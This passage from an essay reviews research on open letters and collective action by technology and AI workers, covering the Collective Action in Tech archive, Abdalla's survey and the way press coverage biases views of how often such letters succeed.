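Belfield surveyed activism by AI researchers and engineers from 2013 to 2019 and compared it with theories about how expert communities influence policy and how workers bargain with employers. His paper explains well why AI workers had influence. But he chose a few prominent examples to illustrate his argument, and Boag and colleagues objected that this did not yet provide a convincing theory of why some campaigns succeed and others fail.

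The Collective Action in Tech archive is much broader. Its researchers searched a news database for words such as "petition" and "open letter" within 25 words of terms such as "employee". They included only actions that involved at least two workers and reached people outside their group. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) lists 506 actions and says that the project "has been put to rest", so the archive is little help with letters from the past few years.

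Collective Action in Tech recorded 119 actions for 2020, including 31 open letters, and found "little evidence" that employers consistently met the letters' demands. In 2021 it counted 69 actions in the United States and 12 new unions. Two of its researchers said in *Why the balance of power in tech is shifting toward workers* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) that workers were turning from quick letters to the slower work of building unions. The group wants workers to build lasting organisations, so it has some reason to judge letters harshly, but anyone can examine its data.

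Gaps in the archive make it harder to judge whether a letter succeeded. According to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 72% of the actions through 2020 took place in the United States, Canada or online, and 58% at seven American companies. News reports do not always give the number of participants. Boag and colleagues also note that the archive lists single actions rather than whole campaigns, which makes it hard to tell what any one letter contributed.

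Abdalla searched American newspapers for actions by Google and Microsoft workers up to March 2025, including actions one person can take alone, such as leaking. Of 11,859 articles, 154 were relevant, and they described 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, a category that includes petitions, each made up 22% of the actions. Reports peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla says the data cannot show whether workers protested less after that or editors lost interest.

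Abdalla also asked current and recent employees with experience of activism to compare 37 tactics. They tended to see the tactics they considered riskier as more effective, with a correlation of 0.58. This measures what activists believe, and only five people completed the full set of comparisons. Abdalla argues from these findings that a more radical wing would help the movement, but a record of how protests ended would support this better than activists' ratings do.

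### The trouble with famous letters

Suppose technology workers write 200 letters and 20 succeed, a rate of 10%. If journalists report 80% of the successes and 10% of the failures, the public hears about 16 successes and 18 failures. A careful reader will then put the success rate at 47%, because she never heard of the other 162 failures.

Bozarth and Budak (2020), in *Beyond the eye-catchers*, note that studies of protest organisations commonly cover only a few well-known ones, partly because finding the rest takes so much work. Research on technology workers' letters has a similar problem, and the least-known letters are even harder to find because many never leave the company.

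The bias toward letters that became public can also make letters look less effective than they are. If 60 people sign an internal letter about parking or parental leave and a manager agrees the same week, newspapers probably won't report it. Letters tend to become public after managers have refused or ignored a private request, so the famous ones may be the harder cases.

The eleven letters in the table are famous, which is why there is enough evidence to grade them. In four of the disputes, counting Dragonfly, the employer eventually did a substantial part of what employees wanted. Even if the eleven were a random sample, four successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 65%. Google employees signed seven of the letters, and both Google and its staff learned from Maven, so the later letters are not independent tests of the same tactic.

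Eleven cases are also too few to separate the explanations. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 64 ways, and the table covers a handful of them. In the OpenAI case, a huge share of employees signed, their skills were scarce, their threat was credible and the leaders were divided, so the case cannot show which of these conditions was necessary.

A researcher could make progress by grading every letter from a single year, such as the 31 from 2020, on the same five steps, but the sample would still leave out letters that never became public. An organiser can find some of those at her own company by asking long-serving colleagues, who will remember letters that outsiders never heard about, including ones whose demands managers quietly granted. She may learn more about her own chances from ten such letters than from the Maven or OpenAI cases.
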